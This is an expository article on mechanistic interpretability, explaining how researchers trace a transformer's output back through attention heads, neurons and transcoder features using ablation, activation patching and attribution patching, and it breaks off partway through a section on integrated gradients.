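# Tracing a model's output back through its computation graph to the simplest explanation

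## Outputs, hidden units and the computation graph

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate values, which its hidden units compute and the user never sees. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks carry out their computations, includes methods for explaining a single output in terms of these units. The researcher works backwards from the output through the network and keeps a short list of the units that caused the output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that such a trace may help people oversee a model by revealing reasoning steps that it does not put into words. Most recent work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

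### From tokens to logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. After "The Colosseum is in", the token "Rome" should have a higher logit, and therefore a higher probability, than "Paris".

Between tokens and logits the transformer keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. The vector begins as the token's embedding, an entry in a learned table, and then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. No layer overwrites the stream. Each one reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, so the stream is a running sum, which Arora and colleagues write as

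rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ, with r₀ = e

where e is the embedding, aᵢ is what the attention heads of layer i add and mᵢ is what its MLP adds. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream at the last position into the logits for the next token.

Only attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a set of weights over the current token and the earlier ones, reads from the streams where the weight is high, and writes a transformed copy into the current token's stream. A layer has several heads, which run in parallel and add their results independently. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time, so an MLP at the end of a sentence can use a word from the beginning only if some head has carried that information forward. The MLP expands the stream into a larger set of neurons, typically four for each dimension of the stream, applies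 a nonlinear function and projects the result back down.

Everything enters the stream by addition, so a component in layer 20 can read directly what a component in layer 3 wrote. The shortest route runs straight from a token's embedding to the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues observe that this route often helps to represent simple word-pair statistics, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Addition also lets a researcher split a logit into one share per component, though layer normalisation complicates the split because it rescales the stream by an amount that depends on the whole stream.

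### The graph and its size

A network can be drawn as a directed graph that runs from the tokens to the logits without loops, with a node for each computed value and an arrow from each value to the values it feeds. The number of nodes depends on how finely the computation is divided. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) give each token position two nodes per layer, one for the stream after attention and one for the stream after the MLP, and count each operation that feeds a node as an edge. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, this gives 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges.

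Nearly all of those edges belong to attention. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so 100 positions give 5,050 pairs of source and target, and 32 heads give 161,600 edges in a single layer. The MLPs and the direct continuation of the stream add 300 more. In the last layer, only the final position matters for the next token, which cuts that layer to 3,203 edges. The number of attention edges grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length.

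Other researchers make each head and each MLP a node. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers often study, has 156 of these nodes (144 heads and 12 MLPs). Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 234 and 1,188 in models of two to four billion parameters. When they treated single MLP neurons as nodes instead, they counted between 229,376 and 350,208.

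### Working back from one output

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) became the standard example of tracing an output back through the model. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers took the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" as the output and first looked for heads that write directly to it. They found a few in the final layers, which they called name mover heads, that place most of their attention on "Mary" and copy the name. They then looked for what directs that attention and found four earlier heads that steer it away from the repeated name. Other heads, one step further back, detect that "John" has already occurred.

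Wang and colleagues' finished explanation has 26 attention heads and does not cover the MLPs. When they switched off the other heads and left all the MLPs running, the model kept 87 per cent of the original logit difference. A set of nodes and edges that is said to produce a behaviour, as these heads are, is called a circuit.

Some evidence suggests that short answers exist more generally. Kervadec and colleagues worked back from the last token in ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that about 0.1 per cent of the edges was enough to recover the most likely next token. Recovering 40 to 60 per cent of the total probability took about 1 per cent of the edges. But 0.1 per cent of five million edges is still about 5,000, more than anyone can read.

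The name-mover circuit describes a behaviour averaged over many sentences, which Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead explains one output on one prompt, building a separate graph for each prompt. In one case, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through units that promote each initial letter, to the answer. Such a graph doesn't guarantee that the same units would produce another acronym.

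The choice of units strongly affects how far the two kinds of explanation diverge. Li and Subramani took 1,000 examples of a task, kept the top 10 per cent of units for each example by estimated importance, and formed a task circuit from the units that recurred in at least half the examples. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6 per cent of each example's own circuit when the units were heads and MLPs, but only 3.9 per cent when they were neurons. A neuron-level trace of one output is thus mostly particular to that output, at least under this way of selecting units. The high figure for heads and MLPs is weaker evidence of a task-specific circuit than it seems, because much the same MLPs appeared for every task, and removing another task's circuit often did about as much damage as removing the task's own.

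### Ablation, sufficiency and necessity

To test whether a unit contributes to the output, a researcher changes the unit and watches the output. Ablation replaces the unit's activation (the value it computes on a given input) with one that lacks the information of interest. The simplest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They also object that zero is arbitrary, because later units may depend on the average activation as a kind of constant.

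They instead used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes what varies across the set and preserves what stays the same. For example, if every prompt has a name in the same place, mean-ablating a head that carries the name removes the information about which name it was but keeps the information that it was a name.

A third option is counterfactual ablation, which replaces the unit's value with the one it takes on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving its activations, and pasting some of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". Pasting a unit that represents the landmark should move the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris". Pasting a unit that represents only that the sentence is in English will have no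 effect, because both prompts are in English. Finding that unit would require pasting from an Italian version of the same sentence. The choice of counterfactual prompt therefore determines which units the experiment can detect. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer this method, citing an argument that replacing activations with zeros or averages puts a network into states it would never reach by itself.

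Ablation can test whether a proposed set of units is sufficient, meaning that it reproduces the output when everything else is ablated, and whether it is necessary, meaning that ablating it destroys the output. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) ran both tests in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any sensible continuation is above 32. They measured the probability of the valid end years minus the probability of the invalid ones, and the intact GPT-2 small scored 81.7 per cent. For the counterfactual prompts, they changed the start year's last two digits to "01", which makes almost every continuation valid.

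- Sufficiency: they fed the "01" prompts to the whole model except along the paths of their circuit, which received the real year. The score was 72.7 per cent, about nine-tenths of the original.
- Necessity: they did the reverse, corrupting the circuit and leaving the rest alone. The score fell to −36.6 per cent, so the model now gave more probability to impossible years than to possible ones.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, state the two quantities formally. Let x be the original prompt, x′ the counterfactual one and M the set of units. Write Y(x, M(x′)) for the output score when the network runs on x while M takes the values it has on x′. Then

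necessity of M = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′))

sufficiency of M = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x′))

We can measure how much of the behaviour disappears when only M changes, and how much comes back when only M is restored to its original values.

A high score on the second formula can be misleading, because a restored unit's value already includes the effects of everything upstream. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one early head and one late neuron. Restoring only the neuron brings back the answer, since its saved value already reflects what the head did. Hanna and colleagues used a harder test, in which the MLPs in the circuit had to recompute their values from partly corrupted inputs.

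A unit can also have one of the two properties without the other. If a unit C responds only when A and B are both active, ablating either one breaks the output, but restoring only one does not repair it. If C needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, and ablating only one changes nothing. Real models contain arrangements of the second kind. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that had been idle or nearly idle took over the copying. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to a standard puzzle about causation, in which Suzy's rock breaks a bottle but Billy's rock was close behind and would have broken it anyway. Anyone who removes units and looks for a drop in the output will therefore underrate units that have a backup.

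Neither test requires the explanation to be small. A complete network is both sufficient and necessary for everything it does, so smallness has to be a separate requirement. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest set of components that works.

### From hand-found circuits to automated tracing

The idea of a circuit comes from work on vision. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, defined it as a subgraph made of features and the weighted connections between them, and found examples by inspecting InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron. One circuit combines features for eyes, snout, fur and tongue to detect a dog's head. *Curve Circuits* (2021) explained from the weights how the network detects curves, then reproduced the behaviour in a network whose weights were set by hand. Elhage and colleagues applied the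 approach to very small transformers without MLPs, and the two GPT-2 studies applied it to behaviours that a model had learned from ordinary text.

All of this work was done by hand. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for connections. It moves from the output towards the input and deletes edges whose ablation makes little difference. On the greater-than task it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which the earlier manual study had already found.

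Choosing the units was harder, because heads and neurons often have several unrelated roles. One InceptionV1 neuron, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built their graphs from learned features, which a separately trained network extracts from the activations and which more often match a nameable concept. In a 70-million-parameter model, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance on subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Some of those nodes, however, were coarse error terms for whatever the features did not capture. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) obtained features by training networks to imitate whole MLP layers. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues developed that approach into the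 single-prompt graphs described above, which Anthropic also applied to its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The move away from neurons may not last, because in 2026 Arora and colleagues found that neurons give circuits as small as learned features do if one reads them before the MLP projects them back into the stream and uses a better scoring method.

### The choices in a trace

Conmy and colleagues describe the manual procedure as three steps: choose a behaviour, with prompts and a measure; choose the units; then ablate repeatedly until only the necessary parts remain. Each step contains further decisions. A person who traces an output has to choose:

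- which output to explain, whether as a single logit, a difference between two logits or the full set of probabilities, and whether on one prompt or many;
- which units to use as nodes;
- what to put in place of a unit's activation when ablating it, including which counterfactual prompt to compare with;
- how to score the contribution of one unit to another without testing millions of edges one at a time;
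- in what order to search the graph, and when to stop;
- which of the surviving units to prune, and which to group together;
- what counts as a simpler explanation, and how much of the computation it may leave out;
- which experiments on the original network would show that the explanation is wrong.

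## Choosing the output to explain and the units to trace

A trace starts from a single number because every scoring method measures how much a unit raised or lowered some quantity. Even before any search begins, the choice of that number and of the units used as nodes affects how short the explanation is.

### One logit or a difference between two

If a model continues the prompt "The parents" with "are", as it might, the simplest target to explain is the logit of "are". Ignoring layer normalisation, each component's direct contribution to that logit is the dot product of the component's output, c, with the token's unembedding vector, w(are). However, adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a component that raised every logit by 5 would get a credit of 5 without affecting the prediction. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting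 the average unembedding vector of the whole vocabulary from w(are).

If the target is instead the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", the contribution becomes

c · (w(are) − w(is))

and the constant cancels without any correction. Much else cancels too. Suppose one unit adds 3 to both logits because a verb is due, while another adds 1 to "are" and takes 1 from "is" because the subject is plural. A trace from the logit of "are" ranks the verb unit first, by 3 to 1. A trace from the difference gives the verb unit 0 and the plural unit 2. The question has changed from "why *are*?" to "why *are* and not *is*?", and the answer now concerns only the number of the subject. If we compared "are" with "were", the plural unit would mostly cancel and units that track tense would remain.

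*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) argues that language models need contrastive explanations because they choose among so many possible outputs. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies the method to errors on realistic benchmarks, tracing the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a plausible alternative. This suits debugging, since someone who notices a mistake usually has a better answer in mind. But a contrastive trace is short partly because it answers a narrow question. It omits the verb unit in the example, which may still be necessary for the model to produce "are" at all.

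A researcher can also contrast two prompts. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was". Applying the unembedding to the hidden state of either prompt gives mostly common function words at every layer. Applying it to the "hot" state minus the "cold" state gives "fried", "crispy" and "delicious" from layer 8 onwards. The result holds only for that pair, so the paper suggests averaging over several comparison prompts.

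Arora and colleagues combine both contrasts. They score each neuron by multiplying the change in its value between "The parents" and "The parent" by its estimated effect on the difference between "are" and "is". A neuron with the same value on both prompts scores zero, however active it is.

### Several logits or an internal direction

Sometimes a prompt has no obvious alternative answer, or the researcher wants to explain the model's whole prediction. Ameisen and colleagues allow several output tokens in one graph and weight each by its probability. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five highest logits as the output to explain.

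Tracing a sum keeps units that tracing a difference would remove. The Dallas trace contained 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. A trace of "Austin" minus "Sacramento" would probably have given that neuron little credit, because it should promote both answers. A broader target also produces a larger graph, as in the edge counts by Kervadec and colleagues.

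The target can be a linear probe's score instead of an output, as in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026). A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a model's activations, and its score is the dot product of a learned direction with the residual stream. In the paper's example, a harassment report quotes a toxic message, and the model then predicts the harmless word "removed". A trace from "removed" explains that prediction but may leave out how the model recognised the toxicity.

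Palit and colleagues tested whether the two targets lead to different units. They built both graphs for the same prompts in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and ablated the features that appeared in only one graph. For toxicity, removing the probe-only features cut the probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the logit-only features changed the next token every time and left the score at 101.8. They conclude that the model represents the concept and chooses the token through separable mechanisms. Their results for truthfulness support this less well, because removing the probe-only features changed the token in 25 per cent of cases, and removing the features common to both graphs lowered the probe score about three times as much as removing the probe-only features did.

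### Heads, layers and neurons

Attention heads and whole MLP layers are the coarsest units in common use. They are parts of the network itself, so they need no additional training and leave nothing out. Graphs built from them can still be large. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each head and MLP a separate node at every token position and splits each head's input into three parts, two that determine where the head attends and one that determines what it copies. On prompts like the "Mary and John" sentence, this gives almost 600,000 edges in GPT-2 small and about 26 million in Llama 3 8B.

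The larger problem is that a whole MLP has too many roles for its presence in a trace to explain much. Neurons are the natural next step down. In recent models an MLP with input x usually computes

h = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

m = W_down h

where σ is a nonlinear function, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and m is what the MLP adds to the stream. Each entry of h is the activation of one neuron. Neurons are also parts of the real network. The usual explanation for their unrelated roles is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over many of them.

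### From autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of undoing superposition. It converts an activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and learns to rebuild the original vector from that list. Tracing from one of its features to another is awkward when an MLP lies between them. Let z be the activation of a feature before the MLP, z′ the activation of a feature after it, and y the MLP's output. A standard score for the connection is the activation times the gradient:

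z · ∂z′/∂z = z · (∂z′/∂y)(∂y/∂z)

The last factor depends on the state of thousands of neurons, and therefore on the whole input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that appears to activate a later feature on one prompt. The score is only a linear approximation around the current input, so it doesn't show whether the surname feature would do the same on another prompt, or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

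A transcoder avoids this by taking the place of the MLP. For an MLP input x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises differences from the real MLP's output. The second penalises the total activation, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

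Each feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which it writes to the stream in proportion to its activation. A feature j in a later layer reads the stream by taking a dot product with eⱼ. The direct contribution of i to j at the same token is therefore

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only zᵢ depends on the prompt, since the dot product comes from the transcoders' weights. Each feature still applies a nonlinearity, but its input before the ReLU is a sum of contributions from earlier features. To include effects that pass through attention, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on the prompt.

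A large fixed dot product between two features does not mean the model uses that connection, because the two features may never be active together. In their 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that a significant proportion of connections appeared to be unused in this way, even among those with the largest positive weights.

Transcoder features seem about as readable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features of each kind from one layer of a 410-million-parameter model, shuffled them, and judged each without knowing which kind it was. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to rank the two.

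### Cross-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder imitates a single MLP. With one in every layer, a trace often contains long chains of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path in which every feature stood for Copenhagen. This repetition may be useful because the residual stream tends to grow in size from layer to layer, so a layer may have to amplify old information to keep newer, larger additions from obscuring it.

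In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x^ℓ for the stream at layer ℓ and a^ℓ for the feature activations there, the equations are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and ŷ^ℓ is the estimate of layer ℓ's MLP output. The training loss is the sum of all layers' squared errors plus a penalty on active features. A single early feature can now replace the whole chain, so the Copenhagen features reduce to one in layer 1. For a capital-city analogy of this kind, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

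The model may not take the shorter path. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder produces the right output by a different mechanism.

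### Reconstruction error and error nodes

No learned dictionary reproduces the model exactly. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model has 10 million features. About 88 of them are active on a typical token, and the normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dictionary of 30 million features has about 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 per cent.

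Small errors in each layer add up. When the researchers ran the 18-layer model with the dictionary in place of all its MLPs, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure leaves out the easiest predictions. Each layer of this replacement model also receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it, which the dictionary was not trained on.

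For tracing, they therefore add the missing part back. On the prompt under study, they compute the difference between the real MLP output and its reconstruction,

error^ℓ = y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ

and insert it as a constant at each layer and token. The corrected model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt. In the graph, each of these constants is an error node. It has edges to later nodes but none coming in, so a path that reaches one stops there with no explanation of where the information came from.

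The damage depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words. Dictionaries tend to do worst on text unlike their training data, which is a problem when the trace is meant to investigate strange behaviour.

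### The case for neurons

Neurons have no reconstruction error, and the main argument against them was that they made circuits too large. Arora and colleagues tested that argument on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Of the four sentence types in their benchmark, the simplest pairs "The parents" with "The parent", and harder ones separate the subject from its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". The target was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. For each sentence type, they scored the units on 300 training pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and evaluated it on 40 new pairs.

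They report two measures on a scale where the intact model scores 1 and a model with every unit ablated scores 0. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, they mean-ablate everything outside it and measure faithfulness, which should be close to 1. To test whether the circuit is necessary, they ablate the circuit itself and measure what they call completeness, which should be close to 0.

Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output m as "neurons". When Arora and colleagues used the MLP's activations h instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinearity acts on each entry of h separately, which encourages the entries to have distinct roles. The entries of m are just coordinates in the stream, and nothing in the architecture favours one set of coordinates over another.

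This left neurons slightly behind the features of Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs. A better scoring method, RelP, closed the gap. With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons also did well when the researchers chose them using only the original sentences, without their pairs. Further tests on two Gemma 2 models had broadly similar results.

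The result comes from templated sentences and a benchmark that compared neurons with SAEs, not with transcoders, so it doesn't show that neurons are as good as learned features in general. The connections were much less compact than the nodes. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80 per cent faithfulness. They accept that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

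Ameisen and colleagues had found the opposite, that both kinds of transcoder beat neurons on every measure. But they discarded all neurons below a fixed activation threshold. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen and colleagues never tested the obvious alternative of running the same tracing method with neurons as the nodes.

### Neurons in disguise

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) compared neurons with transcoders directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) checked 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models for what they call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder point in nearly the same directions as those of a single neuron. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, two-thirds of the way through the network, neuron features made up 8.9 per cent of the dictionary but 63.8 per cent of all feature activations. Neuron features were much less common in early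 layers.

The paper then compares the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder to find which features reflect the real MLP. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while the remaining features scored only about 0.05.

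Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders twice from different random starting points to see which features recurred. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. But at a million features, fewer than half of the recurring ones were neuron features, and a different training method gave 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features. The paper's summary claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP seems too strong, because the paper doesn't explain the many other features that recurred.

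Their test of whole replacement models also favours neurons. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer, typically 32 to 128, and trained a small linear correction to the output. This model's predictions were closer to the original model's than the transcoder models' predictions were, even though it reconstructed the individual MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves reconstruction without bringing the model's behaviour closer to the original's. Without the correction, the neurons did badly at both prediction and reconstruction.

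Transcoder features capture specific concepts better than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the early layers of Gemma 3 4B for units that detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". The text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the pair in 75.6 per cent of cases. The figure for neurons was zero. In another case, the model used three neurons for the colour red that also responded to other things, and the transcoder recombined neurons into features that responded only to red.

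Comparisons of transcoders and neurons in attribution graphs have given mixed results. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that a graph traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. All the neurons together score 1, but a readable graph has to drop most of them, and the dropped ones count as error. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the transcoders in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection scored higher than neurons, but transcoders trained by another method, TopK, did not. In a separate set of graphs from nine transcoders, median scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.66, so between a third and three-fifths of the influence typically ended at error nodes.

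It is risky to dismiss features that do not match neurons, as an example from arithmetic shows. Earlier work had located addition in Llama 3.1 8B in 28 neurons of one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the stream, and removing them all cut accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. Removing only the 24 that match neurons poorly had no noticeable effect, but removing only the other 63 left accuracy at 75.2 per cent. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artefacts of training, but these features seem to matter in combination with the rest, perhaps as a backup.

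The paper examined only two cross-layer transcoders. In both, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. The authors take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections do not match the model's own computation. This fits the Copenhagen example, but a feature that summarises several layers would be unlikely to resemble a single neuron in any case.

### Which unit to use

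Unlike neurons and heads, learned features require training a dictionary before any tracing can begin. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. The dictionary can be reused for every later trace of the same model, but a different model needs a new one. Cross-layer transcoders have more parameters per feature than per-layer ones but need fewer features, and they performed as well or better when trained with the same amount of compute.

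| Unit | Training | Missing from the graph | Readability | Resemblance to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | None | Nothing | Poor, since each has many roles | Actual parts |
| MLP neurons | None | Only what the researcher drops | Good at their strongest activations, worse at weaker ones | Actual parts |
| SAE features | One dictionary for each place in the model | Reconstruction error | Good | Describe activations but leave the MLPs between them unexplained |
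| Per-layer transcoder features | One dictionary per layer | Reconstruction error | Good, including for narrow concepts | Imitate each MLP, most closely where they match neurons |
| Cross-layer transcoder features | One large dictionary for all layers | Reconstruction error | Good, with the shortest paths | May skip steps that the model takes |

Neurons are the practical choice for a model without a dictionary, or for many checkpoints of a model in training. They also suit questions about late layers, where transcoder features largely duplicate them. Transcoders are easier to justify in early layers and for narrow concepts that no single neuron represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders less than four times as wide as the MLP they replace. Researchers can follow the same tracing procedure with either choice, because the method of Ameisen and colleagues also runs on per-layer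 transcoders or plain neurons.

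## Scoring how much one unit contributes to another

After choosing an output and a set of units, a researcher scores every edge between the units so that the search can follow strong connections and ignore weak ones. The most direct way to score an edge is to change that connection and rerun the model. Methods that use less compute estimate the effect of that change from gradients, or from the size of the vectors that units write to the residual stream.

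### Activation patching

Let u be the output of an earlier unit on the original prompt x, and u′ its output on a counterfactual prompt x′. Let v be a later unit that reads u, and let Y be the output score under study, such as a difference between two logits. Activation patching runs the model on x but gives v the value u′, while every other unit still receives u. The score of the edge is the resulting change in the output:

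effect(u → v) = Y(x, with v receiving u′) − Y(x)

A large negative value means the connection supported the output. This value comes from an experiment on the real network, so researchers judge scores that need less compute by how well they match it.

Like other counterfactual ablations, it depends on the choice of x′ and underrates a connection that has a backup. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, warn that even exact scores may give a worse circuit than a method like ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and so accounts for earlier removals.

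The main drawback is that the method needs one forward pass per edge for each pair of prompts. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when the nodes are heads and MLPs. The method is impractical for single neurons in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### Attribution patching

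Attribution patching replaces the experiment with a straight-line estimate. The gradient of Y describes how the output responds to a very small change in a unit's input, and the method assumes that the same rate holds for the whole change from u to u′:

effect(u → v) ≈ (u′ − u) · ∂Y/∂(input of v)

The input to a unit v is the sum of earlier units' outputs, so the gradient is the same for every edge into v. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give all the differences u′ − u, and one backward pass on x gives all the gradients. Each edge then needs only a dot product, so scoring all the edges takes three passes instead of 32,491.

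The score's meaning depends on which run the researcher takes the gradient from. A gradient from the original run estimates the effect of substituting the counterfactual value, which tests whether the unit is necessary for the behaviour. Li and Subramani instead take the gradient from the counterfactual run, which estimates how much of the behaviour restoring the original value brings back.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimates with real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true effects and were, on average, about twice as large. Even so, ranking edges by these scores and keeping the top ones recovered previously published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Ranking can still work despite large errors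 in the individual scores, as long as the important edges come out near the top. Syed and colleagues therefore suggest using attribution patching to narrow down the edges and ACDC to refine the result.

### Saturation and cancellation

Errors that rank an important unit too low are more harmful, because the researcher may never test that unit. Kramár and colleagues identify two common causes of these errors.

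One source of error in attribution patching is saturation. Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens, and the first has a score 6 points higher than the second. The softmax function gives the first token an attention weight of 0.998. If patching changes the difference to −2, the weight falls to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But attribution patching uses the gradient at the starting point, where the softmax curve is almost flat, so it predicts a drop of only 0.02, about a fortieth of the actual effect.

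The same problem can affect every unit at once. Some researchers measure how far the output is from the intact model's prediction using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. When nothing has changed, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is also zero.

The other cause is cancellation. A unit may raise the output directly by 10 and lower it by 9 through later units, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 11 per cent, giving −9.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which is 99 per cent too low. Cancellation also occurs between prompts, where the scores of a unit that raises the output on some and lowers it on others can average to zero. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking absolute values before averaging.

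They offer a fix for each cause. For the queries and keys that determine where a head attends, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less computation than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution, and average the absolute scores. A unit whose direct and indirect effects cancel in the full calculation will usually get a high score when one of the indirect routes is blocked.

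Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the rest of the network rather than to the patched unit. If patching changes an activation from a to a + δ, then

Y(a + δ) − Y(a) = ∇Y · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Y. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The second measures how much the output curves along the direction of the change, and it depends on everything between the unit and the output. In three model families this curvature was between 2 and 66 times the curvature of the unit's own nonlinearity, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This does not contradict the finding about saturated attention, because Zhang and Wang scored whole heads and neurons, whereas queries and keys feed straight into the softmax.

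Computing the second term takes one more backward pass, and dividing its size by that of the first term flags unreliable scores. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names ranked seventh by its true effect on the "Mary and John" task but only 27th by attribution patching. The check flagged this head, and the correction raised it to 12th. For the five most important units on that task, the correction reduced the average error from 18 per cent of the range of true effects to 12 per cent. Splitting the change into five small steps, with a correction at each, reduced it to 3 per cent.

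The correction does not always help. On the same task in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent, though five steps reduced it to 18. On factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B, five steps reduced the error only from 53 to 49 per cent.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by measuring the slope at many points between the two prompts instead of only at one end. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method to score the inputs of a network. For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of input i is

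IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

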